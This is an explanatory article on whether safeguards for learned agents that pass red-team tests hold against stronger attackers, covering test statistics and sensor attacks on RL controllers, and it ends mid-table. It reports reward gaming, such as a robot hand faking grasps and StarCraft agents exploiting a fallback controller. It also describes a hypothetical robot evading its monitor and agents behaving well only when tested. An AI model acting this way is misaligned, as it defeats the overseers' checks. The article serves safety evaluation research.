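# Will safeguards tested against weaker adversaries hold against more capable agents?

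## What does it mean to test a safeguard against an adversary?

Adversarial testing checks a safeguard by letting people or programs try to defeat it. A safeguard here is anything developers use to stop unsafe behaviour by a learned agent, such as a speed limit, a program that watches the agent, a filter on its actions or training that makes it refuse certain requests. The agent and its safeguards together form the defended system. An attacker is any person, program or agent that searches for a way to make that system fail, and an exploit is a way that works repeatedly. Developers usually supply the first attackers by hiring or building a red team. They give it limited time and a limited number of attempts, then fix the failures it finds before release.

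A test is harder to interpret when the red team finds nothing. Both the agent that the developers then deploy and the outsiders who later attack it may be more capable than the people and programs that did the testing. It is far from obvious what passing the test implies about these adversaries.

### Agents, envelopes, monitors and shields

Many learned agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number (the reward). Training adjusts the agent's rule for picking actions (its policy) to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) writes that quantity as E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where R(s_t, a_t)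 is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. What the designers reward can differ from what they want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets.

Nobody writes such a policy by hand or can tell from reading it what the agent will do in every situation. Developers therefore set an operating envelope, the situations and actions within which the agent may run. Car and aircraft engineers use the term "operational design domain", and the European aviation regulator EASA lists environment, geography and time of day among its possible limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that the boundary is hard to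 draw for learned components, because engineers often use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the agent as it runs and raises an alarm or hands over control when the agent leaves the envelope. The handover often follows a design called Simplex, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies to learned controllers. The learned controller runs while the monitored conditions hold. When they fail, a much simpler controller takes over. Engineers have verified that this controller is safe within a defined envelope. It may be slow and clumsy, because it only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety.

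A shield is a runtime filter that checks single actions and blocks or replaces those that a model of the environment marks as unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer describe two versions. A pre-shield offers the agent only the permitted actions, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, such as braking. For a continuous quantity like speed, the filter can project the command back into the safe range, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Engineers compute the permitted actions in advance from the model, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states that the resulting safety holds "within the assumed model".

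### A warehouse robot and 3,000 attempts

For example, a warehouse robot might carry parcels among human workers. Its policy is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each delivery, so working faster earns more reward. A runtime monitor reads the robot's laser scanner and can apply the brakes. It must keep the robot below half a metre per second whenever a person is within three metres.

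The hypothetical robot has ordinary parts. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) ran mobile robots with top speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second among walking people. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the industrial safety standard ISO 10218 provides for "speed and separation monitoring", in which the robot slows down so that it always keeps a protective distance from people. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a simple version of this rule. The controller multiplies the robot's nominal speed by a factor s(d), where d is the distance to the nearest person. The factor is 0 inside a protective field that ends at distance d₀ and 1 beyond a warning field that ends at d₁. Between d₀ and d₁, it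 rises in a straight line, (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀). A straight line is practical because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance testing.

Now the warehouse operator brings in a red team. In each attempt, a tester sets up a scene, such as a worker stepping out from behind a rack or a pallet jutting into the aisle, and lets the robot drive. The testers measure speed and distance with their own cameras because the robot's scanner may be what fails. An attempt succeeds if the robot exceeds the limit near a person. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker makes the defended system fail, under a stated budget of attempts. Here the team makes 3,000 attempts and none succeeds, so the measured rate is zero.

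The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that failing to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low, and that red teams with limited access or resources frequently miss bugs.

### Where the attacker stands

It also matters which attacker's search the 3,000 attempts imitated. Attackers can be in quite different positions relative to the robot, and the evidence differs for each position.

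An adversary can disturb what the agent senses. In the warehouse, someone might add noise to the scanner's readings or stick reflective tape on a rack so that the scanner returns a false distance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these observation attacks from attacks on the dynamics, in which the attacker pushes the robot or alters its physics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the literature from 2021 to 2025 and found that most attacks on reinforcement-learning agents disturb the state, and that tampered observations are among the most studied. Researchers can run such attacks in a simulator, set the size of the disturbance and measure how much the agent's performance drops.

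The attacker can instead be an opponent that acts in the same environment but has no access to the agent's sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports the classic demonstration. In one simulated contest, a robot had to cross a finish line while an opponent tried to stop it. A normal opponent won 47% of the time. An opponent trained against this particular robot won 86% of the time, although it never stood up and was trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the robot. The best-known later results of this kind come from the board game Go.

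*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a case closer to the warehouse. The opponent is a simulated pedestrian who is not allowed to cross the road to the robot, and so can affect it only by being seen. The researchers trained five robots and, for each robot, three hostile pedestrians. In a typical failure, the pedestrian loiters at a corner and the robot freezes. A stopped robot does not break a speed limit, and the experiment measured lost reward, so the results bear more on reliability than on safety.

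In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) searched for violations of safety rules. Their algorithm steers a second vessel until the vessel under test violates a collision regulation. The second vessel must itself obey the rules, so any violation is the fault of the tested policy. The search ends after a fixed number of evaluations. This is very close to what the warehouse red team does, except that software replaces the testers.

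The remaining possible adversary is the contained agent, whose behaviour the safeguard is meant to limit. It can get around the safeguard without an outsider's involvement or any malice. The speed limit reduces the number of deliveries the robot can make, so a manoeuvre that gets it past people at full speed without triggering the monitor would earn more reward. Once the robot has stumbled on such a manoeuvre, continued training will reinforce it. Suppose a tall parcel on the robot's left side blocks part of the scanner's view. A policy that puts tall parcels on the side where people walk would deliver faster without setting off an alarm.

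Evidence for this case comes from Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them reported for the first time by the researchers involved. A robot hand rewarded by people watching it on video learned to hold itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In an experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where they could command their troops, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought for them. This second example should worry anyone who designs a Simplex handover, because the fallback controller had become part of the agents' strategy.

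These are case reports, though, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so they can't show how often such failures occur. Most of them also involve loopholes in a reward or a simulator that no red team had examined. They are strong evidence that a search for reward can find gaps that designers overlooked, but they provide very little evidence about safeguards that have already survived thousands of hostile attempts, which are harder targets.

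*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings built so that a model could score well through an action its developers or users did not intend. It compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The experimenters favoured exploits that take little skill so that they could compare weak and strong models. The results therefore show how readily a model uses an exploit that is easy to find, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would find a hidden one.

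Most of the experiments involve attackers who target the sensors or opponents in the environment, but the worry about more capable agents is about the contained agent itself, so applying the results to it requires a further argument. One obstacle is that a hired attacker works for the red team and reports every exploit it finds. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluations stay informative about deployment only if they allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Such a system could behave well whenever it recognised that it was being tested.

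### From a weaker attacker to a stronger one

Let c be the strength of an attacker, and p(c) the probability that a campaign by an attacker of that strength finds an exploit. This definition assumes a fixed test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) stresses that a measured failure rate depends on the attack method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as on the model. If these stay the same, what does the rate at which attackers up to strength c have found exploits imply about an attacker of greater strength c′?

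If the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, it can copy the weaker one, so at its best p(c′) is at least as large as p(c). After a clean result, this lower bound is uninformative because the estimate of p(c) is close to zero. The warehouse operator needs an upper bound on p(c′), and the observations at strength c don't provide one, because the 3,000 attempts would look the same whether the curve stayed flat beyond c or rose sharply just past it. An upper bound requires a further premise, such as a trend across attackers of several known strengths or a proof that the safeguard holds against any attacker.

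Kaur leaves this problem open too. Adaptive attacks, developed against the particular defence under test, could change the statistics of testing for rare harms. Kaur calls how they scale the most important open question for the paper's results.

### What attacker strength consists of

Although written as a single letter, an attacker's strength combines compute, skill, number of attempts and degree of access to the defended system. For example, a person who can read the monitor's code has an advantage over one who can only watch from outside. Security certifiers have long distinguished such factors. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guidance document from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity.

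Certifiers combine these factors into one score by giving points for each, but the relative weights are a convention. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compared two schemes. In the general one, elapsed time can contribute up to 19 points and expertise up to 8. In the one for smartcards, the step of finding an attack gets at most 6 points for time and 7 for expertise. The weight of an extra month of work relative to an extra expert is thus quite different in the two schemes, and a ranking of attackers by total score can change with the scheme.

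Learned agents make the problem worse, because an adversary can be stronger on one component and weaker on another. The warehouse testers can read the monitor's code and know how people behave in aisles, but they get 3,000 attempts. The robot's policy has never had access to the code, but its training may run to millions of steps. Neither is stronger on every component, so "c′ is greater than c" has no clear meaning for this pair until someone specifies which components matter.

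It is more useful to ask how the stronger attacker differs from the red team. It may make more attempts of the same kinds, which testers can reasonably address by running a larger campaign. It may use each near miss to choose the next attempt, so that the same 3,000 attempts fall mostly where the monitor is weakest. Or it may use new kinds of attack that the red team would never have produced at any budget. The tall parcel is an example of this last difference. If the testers always loaded the robot themselves and always loaded it evenly, none of their 3,000 attempts included a blocked scanner, and running three million would not have changed that.

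## What does a test that finds no exploit prove?

The warehouse red team had no success in 3,000 attempts, which puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If p is the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians look for the p at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

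This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their keyhole operations. They give it for series of more than 30 patients. For the robot, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1% per attempt.

The bound means that a robot with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would have passed this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate is anywhere near 0.1%, because a robot with a much lower rate would have passed too. Kaur turns the calculation round and asks how often a system with a given failure rate produces a clean result. The answer, again (1 − p)^n, is the false-certification probability:

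| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing language models, and the second matches the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass the robot's 3,000-attempt test 74% of the time. The test can easily expose a robot that fails once in 100 attempts, but it can hardly distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

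Independence is a strong assumption. Testers tend to write a limited number of scenes and run variations on each. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. If the 3,000 attempts were 120 scenes with 25 variations each, and ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The red team would then have the equivalent of about 880 independent attempts and a bound near 0.34%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Either way, clustering makes a clean result easier to get. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats a language model's repeated answers as independent trials but warns that shared server conditions may correlate them too,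 which would make the error bars too narrow.

The bound also covers only failures the testers can detect. If their cameras caught only half of all violations, the bound on the true rate would double to 0.2%.

### More tries

If a stronger attacker uses the same mix of attacks as the red team but makes K attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At p = 0.1% and K = 10,000, that is 99.995%. Fifty robots that each pass a person 200 times a day have 10,000 encounters daily, although these are presumably less hostile than the red team's scenes.

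So the test does not rule out a near-certain failure, but it does not predict one either, since 0.1% is only the highest rate compatible with the test at the chosen confidence level. At a true rate of one in a million, the same 10,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of producing any success. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

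The alternative is to start with a probability distribution over p, called a prior, update it on the clean result and average over the updated distribution. If the prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance of at least one success in the next 10,000 attempts is about 77%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, it is about 52%. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet even after 3,000 attempts the resulting estimates differ by 25 percentage points. An operator who knows how the brakes and scanner work should be able to choose a better prior than either.

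Operators can account for a larger number of attempts by running more tests. To be 95% confident that K attempts have no more than a 5% chance of producing a failure, the operator needs p, the chance of failure per attempt, to be below 0.05/K. Showing this takes about 60 × K test attempts without a failure. For K = 10,000, that is 600,000 attempts, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly in a real aisle.

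*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated tries on five fairly small language models. Each model received 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and another model judged the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

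Some of these hits may be mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark 63% of the requests after 10,000 answers to each. But the same judge marked far fewer of Olmo's requests, so such errors explain the Llama figure only if they are much more common on Llama's answers.

### Better aim

An attacker can also do better by choosing its attempts well. Suppose the red team picks attack x with probability q(x), the new attacker picks it with probability a(x), and the attack succeeds with probability f(x). The red team's success rate is then Σ q(x)f(x) and the new attacker's is Σ a(x)f(x). If the new attacker picks no attack more than M times as often as the red team did, then a(x) ≤ M q(x) for every x, and so

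Σ a(x)f(x) ≤ M Σ q(x)f(x).

The new attacker's rate is at most M times the red team's. With the robot's bound of 0.1%, the new bound is 1% if M = 10 and 10% if M = 100. If M = 1,000, the bound is 100%, which doesn't limit the rate.

An attacker can reach a factor of 1,000 just by knowing one weak spot. Suppose the red team drew its scenes evenly from 1,000 types, and the robot always fails in one of them, where a worker steps out between two particular racks. The 3,000 attempts would have included that scene three times on average, with a 5% chance of missing it altogether. An attacker who stages that scene every time has M = 1,000 and always succeeds.

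This worst case requires the failures to lie exactly where the new attacker concentrates its attempts. An attacker with mistaken ideas about the robot could be less likely to find a failure than the red team was. But an attacker that learns from near misses shifts its attempts towards the failures, and a policy that is still in training can do the same.

If a stronger attacker makes K attempts and is M times as likely as the red team to succeed on each, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most K × M × 3/n, where n is the number of attempts the red team made without a success. To keep that below 5%, the red team needs 60 × K × M such attempts, or 600 million for K = 10,000 and M = 1,000. The operator also has to estimate M, which means predicting where a stronger attacker would look, and the red team's records contain no information about that.

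### New kinds of attack

If the red team would never have chosen some attack, q(x) is zero for that attack and no finite M satisfies the inequality. The clean result then gives no bound for an attacker who does choose it. Kaur constructs a case where all the harm lies in a region that the test almost never samples but that almost always comes up in deployment. The test comes out clean, yet the deployed system fails nearly every time.

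The tall parcel is such a region for testers who always loaded the robot evenly. Even if the robot sped past someone every time it carried a tall parcel, the 0.1% bound would still be correct for evenly loaded robots.

To apply the bound from one situation to the other, the operator needs an assumption that links them, such as that the monitor works equally well however the robot is loaded. An engineer might be able to defend or refute that assumption by looking at where the scanner sits, but the 3,000 attempts provide no evidence for it.

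Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts for language models with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the attack prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the user queries, so the sets don't represent ordinary traffic. Their designers wanted them to resemble real attacks, and they might, but Kaur knows of no public collection of real attacks large enough to check.

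### How far a clean result should shift a belief

A regulator deciding whether to allow the robot wants to know how much more confident the clean result should make it. Kaur answers with a comparison of two hypotheses. Under the first, the system is unsafe and fails at rate p_u. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at the lower rate p_s = r × p_u. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by the likelihood ratio

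Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the robot's 3,000 clean attempts give Λ = 0.22. A regulator who started at even odds would then put the chance that the robot is unsafe at 18%. If both rates are ten times lower, Λ is 0.86 and the chance is still 46%, because the same number of clean attempts is weaker evidence against a rarer failure.

Solving for n gives the number of clean attempts needed to shrink the odds to a fraction τ of their old value:

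n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

With r = 0.5, cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 attempts when the unsafe rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 460,514 when it is 0.001%. The right τ depends on the stakes. For a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, τ is 0.01. That takes 9,204 attempts when the unsafe rate is 0.1%, about three times as many as the warehouse team made.

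Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. If the budget allows at most 100,000 attempts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, again with r = 0.5. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. Clean results are more informative for common harms. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure.

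All of this depends on counting attempts correctly. When an expert mounts an adaptive attack, asking a hundred questions that are each shaped by the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the questions are neither independent nor alike. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by miscounting trials. If the warehouse testers adjusted each scene based on the last, their 3,000 attempts might amount to a handful of trials, and applying the rule of three to 3,000 would be badly wrong.

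A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the red team is good at telling unsafe systems from acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign that finds no exploit provides |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits of evidence, and each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one such campaign provides 3.17 bits, which divides those odds by nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed set of prompts takes about 4,400 unsuccessful prompts if each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 0.05% chance against an acceptable one.

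With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, a clean campaign yields only 0.58 bits, and five of them together yield 2.92. This second team has the same success rate against unsafe systems as the first, but it succeeds against acceptable ones almost as often, so its clean results are weak evidence of which kind it faced. A clean campaign from a red team that seldom succeeds against anything is also weak evidence, yielding 0.29 bits with q₁ = 0.2 and q₀ = 0.02.

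A laboratory can measure q₁ by running the campaign on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report the result. Even a measured q₁ may be too high for the agent being tested. If the agent recognises the test and behaves well throughout, the campaign is less likely to expose it than the control. Every attempt then also depends on the agent's single decision to behave well, so more attempts cannot provide evidence beyond what that decision reveals.

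The same formula applies to a stronger attacker. Let the unsafe hypothesis be that an attacker of strength c′ can break the robot's safeguard, and suppose this requires a kind of attack the red team doesn't have. The red team is then equally likely to succeed whether the hypothesis is true or false. So q₁ equals q₀, and a clean result provides zero bits about the stronger attacker, however many campaigns the team runs.

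Kaur acknowledges several limitations. The mathematics is elementary, and the core bound dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumed from sparse published estimates, and the pairs of q₁ and q₀ are illustrative and don't describe an actual red team. q₀ is especially hard to estimate because doing so requires a system known to be acceptable. The claim that testing cannot feasibly rule out rare harms also assumes that the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/p, which may not hold for adaptive attacks.

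### Reaching rarer failures

Direct sampling needs about 1/p samples to see a single event of probability p, according to *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers direct sampling infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% by direct sampling would take some 10¹¹ answers from a language model, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Researchers have partly avoided this problem by using other methods to estimate the probability of rare events.

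Importance sampling makes a rare event more common during the test, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a tall parcel sits on the robot's left side in one delivery out of 10,000. The testers load the robot that way in half of 1,000 runs and see ten failures, all with the tall parcel. They weight each failure by the ratio of the real frequency to the test frequency, which is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The estimated failure rate is 10/1,000 × 1/5,000, or two in a million deliveries. With direct sampling, the testers would need about 500,000 deliveries to see one such failure. The weights are the same kind of ratio that M capped in the argument about better aim, but here the testers know both distributions.

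With a language model, it is hard to find a sampler that produces the rare failures often and in roughly their natural proportions. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample from that version and reweight the answers. They match the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues use gradient steps to adjust the model's weights so that a rare event becomes more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For the appearance of particular words with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, their method needed over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, even counting training.

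Other methods break the rare event into more likely steps. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and sort the unfinished ones by how promising they look. They copy the promising ones, drop some of the others and adjust how much each remaining answer counts so that the estimate stays unbiased.

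In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do something similar with prompts. They keep the tenth of prompts that produced the longest answers, generate variations on them, and repeat until the answers pass a set length. They then multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate the probability of an answer that long. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeds 6,000 tokens (word fragments) on 2.3 in 10,000 of their prompts. They used 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with the same number would be expected to find less than one case.

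This is real progress on the problem of more tries. An operator who could establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would have little to fear from 10,000 further attempts, and even an attacker with M = 1,000 would succeed at most once in a million attempts. But the evidence at such low rates comes from easy cases. Yang and colleagues used two small models and events such as a given word appearing within 50 tokens, because they could check the answer independently only for events like these. Their method can also underestimate the failure rate, because the altered model may never produce some paths to failure, and the samples it does produce don't show that any are missing.

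A better estimator also doesn't settle which distribution of prompts to test. Angell, Yang, Liu and their colleagues each fix a prompt and measure how often the model's randomness leads to failure. Eshra and colleagues vary the prompt, but draw it from a distribution built from the vocabulary of a chosen language model. Swapping that model for another changed the estimated rate for the same system and behaviour by up to a factor of a hundred. They present their figures as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often failures occur in deployment. Angell and colleagues also use extreme value statistics to forecast the worst case over unseen requests, but they draw these requests from the same pool as the ones they measured.

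An attacker can use prompts outside the pool that was tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, with no instruction to make it more effective. For one question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For one of the rewordings, the estimate was 0.28. Direct sampling can confirm the higher estimate but is far too slow to check the lower one, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the lower estimate is right, a red team that asked only the original question, a million times, would have had an 88% chance of getting no harmful answer.

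## What happens to reinforcement-learning controllers when the attacker gets stronger?

Simulated robots allow some of the cleanest measurements of what a stronger attacker can do, because researchers can run the same controller in the same simulator thousands of times and change only the attacker.

### Tampering with the sensors

In the standard experiment, the attacker alters the sensor readings before they reach the controller. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state s with ŝ, but can't change any reading by more than a fixed amount ε. The attacker can't directly move the robot or anything around it. Similarly, falsifying a car's GPS reading doesn't move the car, but can make it steer as though it were somewhere else. The controllers in these experiments drive simulated bodies, such as the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant, and earn reward mainly for moving forward.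 The researchers measure how much reward the controllers still earn under attack.

Finding the most damaging attack on a fixed controller is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. For the attacker, a controller that has stopped learning is just another part of the environment. The attacker sees s and chooses ŝ. The controller then picks action a with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Together these steps give

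p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

For the attacker, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning environment in which each action is an altered reading. If the attacker receives −r whenever the controller receives r, the attacker's best policy is the most damaging attack possible within ε. This result came from earlier work by some of the researchers who later turned it into a practical attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Later papers call the attack SA-RL. It needs no access to the controller's internals, because the attacker only has to run the controller and watch what happens.

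In theory, an optimal attack exists under mild conditions, but researchers have to train a neural network to approximate it. Problems such as a poor learning rate or an unlucky random seed can leave the attacking network poorly trained, which makes a fragile controller look robust.

The same reasoning applies to the warehouse robot and its monitor. The red team could treat the robot, scanner and brakes as one environment and reward the attacker whenever the robot breaks the speed limit near a person. If the monitor stores past readings, they become part of the state. Reversing the delivery reward would be a poor choice because the attacker might learn to make the robot stand still.

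Better neural networks alone would not remove the weakness. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid with a target and some traps, and computed the agent's best policy exactly, without a neural network. An attacker who could shift the apparent position of the agent by one square made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that took earlier observations into account avoided almost all of the damage.

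### From random noise to trained attackers

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks of increasing sophistication. Random noise requires no knowledge of the controller. A critic-based attack uses an estimate of how much reward each action will bring to alter the controller's readings so that it chooses a poor action. The maximal-action-difference attack changes the controller's action as much as it can, whether or not the change does harm. Robust Sarsa trains its own, more stable estimate of each action's value before attacking. SA-RL learns the whole attack by trial and error.

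Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced an attack called PA-AD in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. A learned component selects the direction in which to push the controller's action, and a separate calculation finds the altered sensor readings that push it furthest that way. The learned component has less to search through because most controllers have far fewer actions than sensor readings. However, the attacker must know the controller's network.

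The table gives the average reward of undefended controllers over 50 episodes, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic-based | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
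| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The controllers kept between 66% and 93% of their reward under random noise. Under the strongest attack, Hopper kept 5% and Walker2d 18%, while HalfCheetah and Ant had negative rewards because they ran backwards. Damage did not always increase with the strength of the attack. The critic-based attack did less damage than noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD did less than SA-RL on HalfCheetah.

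Controllers with a defence are more like a safeguard that has just passed its developer's tests. One of them, SA-PPO, learned to keep its actions steady when its readings shift. Its reward on Ant was 4,292 without an attack, 4,986 under random noise, 4,805 under the critic-based attack and 4,662 under maximal action difference, so a red team with only these three attacks would have seen no loss. But Robust Sarsa reduced the reward to 3,412, SA-RL to 2,511 and PA-AD to −1,296.

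Training a controller against a strong attacker also helped it against other attacks, but did not prepare it well for a stronger attacker. Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the controller and training an SA-RL attacker, a defence called ATLA. Their most robust Ant controller earned a reward of 5,359 without an attack, 5,240 under maximal action difference, 4,136 under Robust Sarsa and 3,765 under SA-RL. When Sun and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD, it earned 220, which is 96% less than without an attack but far better than the undefended controller's −2,580.

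The attacks SA-RL and PA-AD would do equal damage if both reached their optimum in theory. Sun and colleagues trained both for the same number of steps on Atari video games, where the controller sees whole screen images. In Pong, one controller scored 21 points without an attack, 20 under SA-RL and −21, the lowest possible score, under PA-AD. Someone who tested the controller only with SA-RL would have seen it lose one point to an attack proven optimal in principle, which would have suggested that the controller was nearly immune.

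The results of Zhang and colleagues show signs of the same problem. They trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers for each controller and kept the most damaging one. The older Robust Sarsa attack still did more harm against 5 of their 28 controllers. An optimal attacker would always do at least as much harm as Robust Sarsa, although some of the gaps are small for averages over 50 episodes.

### 2,328 attackers for each controller

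In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether the usual number of attackers is enough. Earlier work typically trained between 30 and 200 attackers for each controller. Andam et al. trained 2,328: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa. They used 776 combinations of training settings and repeated each three times.

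They attacked controllers that each had one of six defences. SA-Reg penalises a controller for changing its action when its readings shift, as SA-PPO does. Radial trains the controller using a pessimistic bound on its training loss. WocaR-RL uses an extra network to estimate the worst-case reward. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the controller and training an attacker (SA-RL and PA-AD, respectively). Advis, the team's own method, estimates the worst case by reweighting runs the controller has already made in training. The table shows the controller's lowest reward against any attacker in each family, with the lowest in each row in bold.

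| Body | Defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA-Reg | 4,903 | **3,796** | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah | Radial | 4,054 | **4,028** | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | **343** | 447 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | **1,934** | 2,115 |
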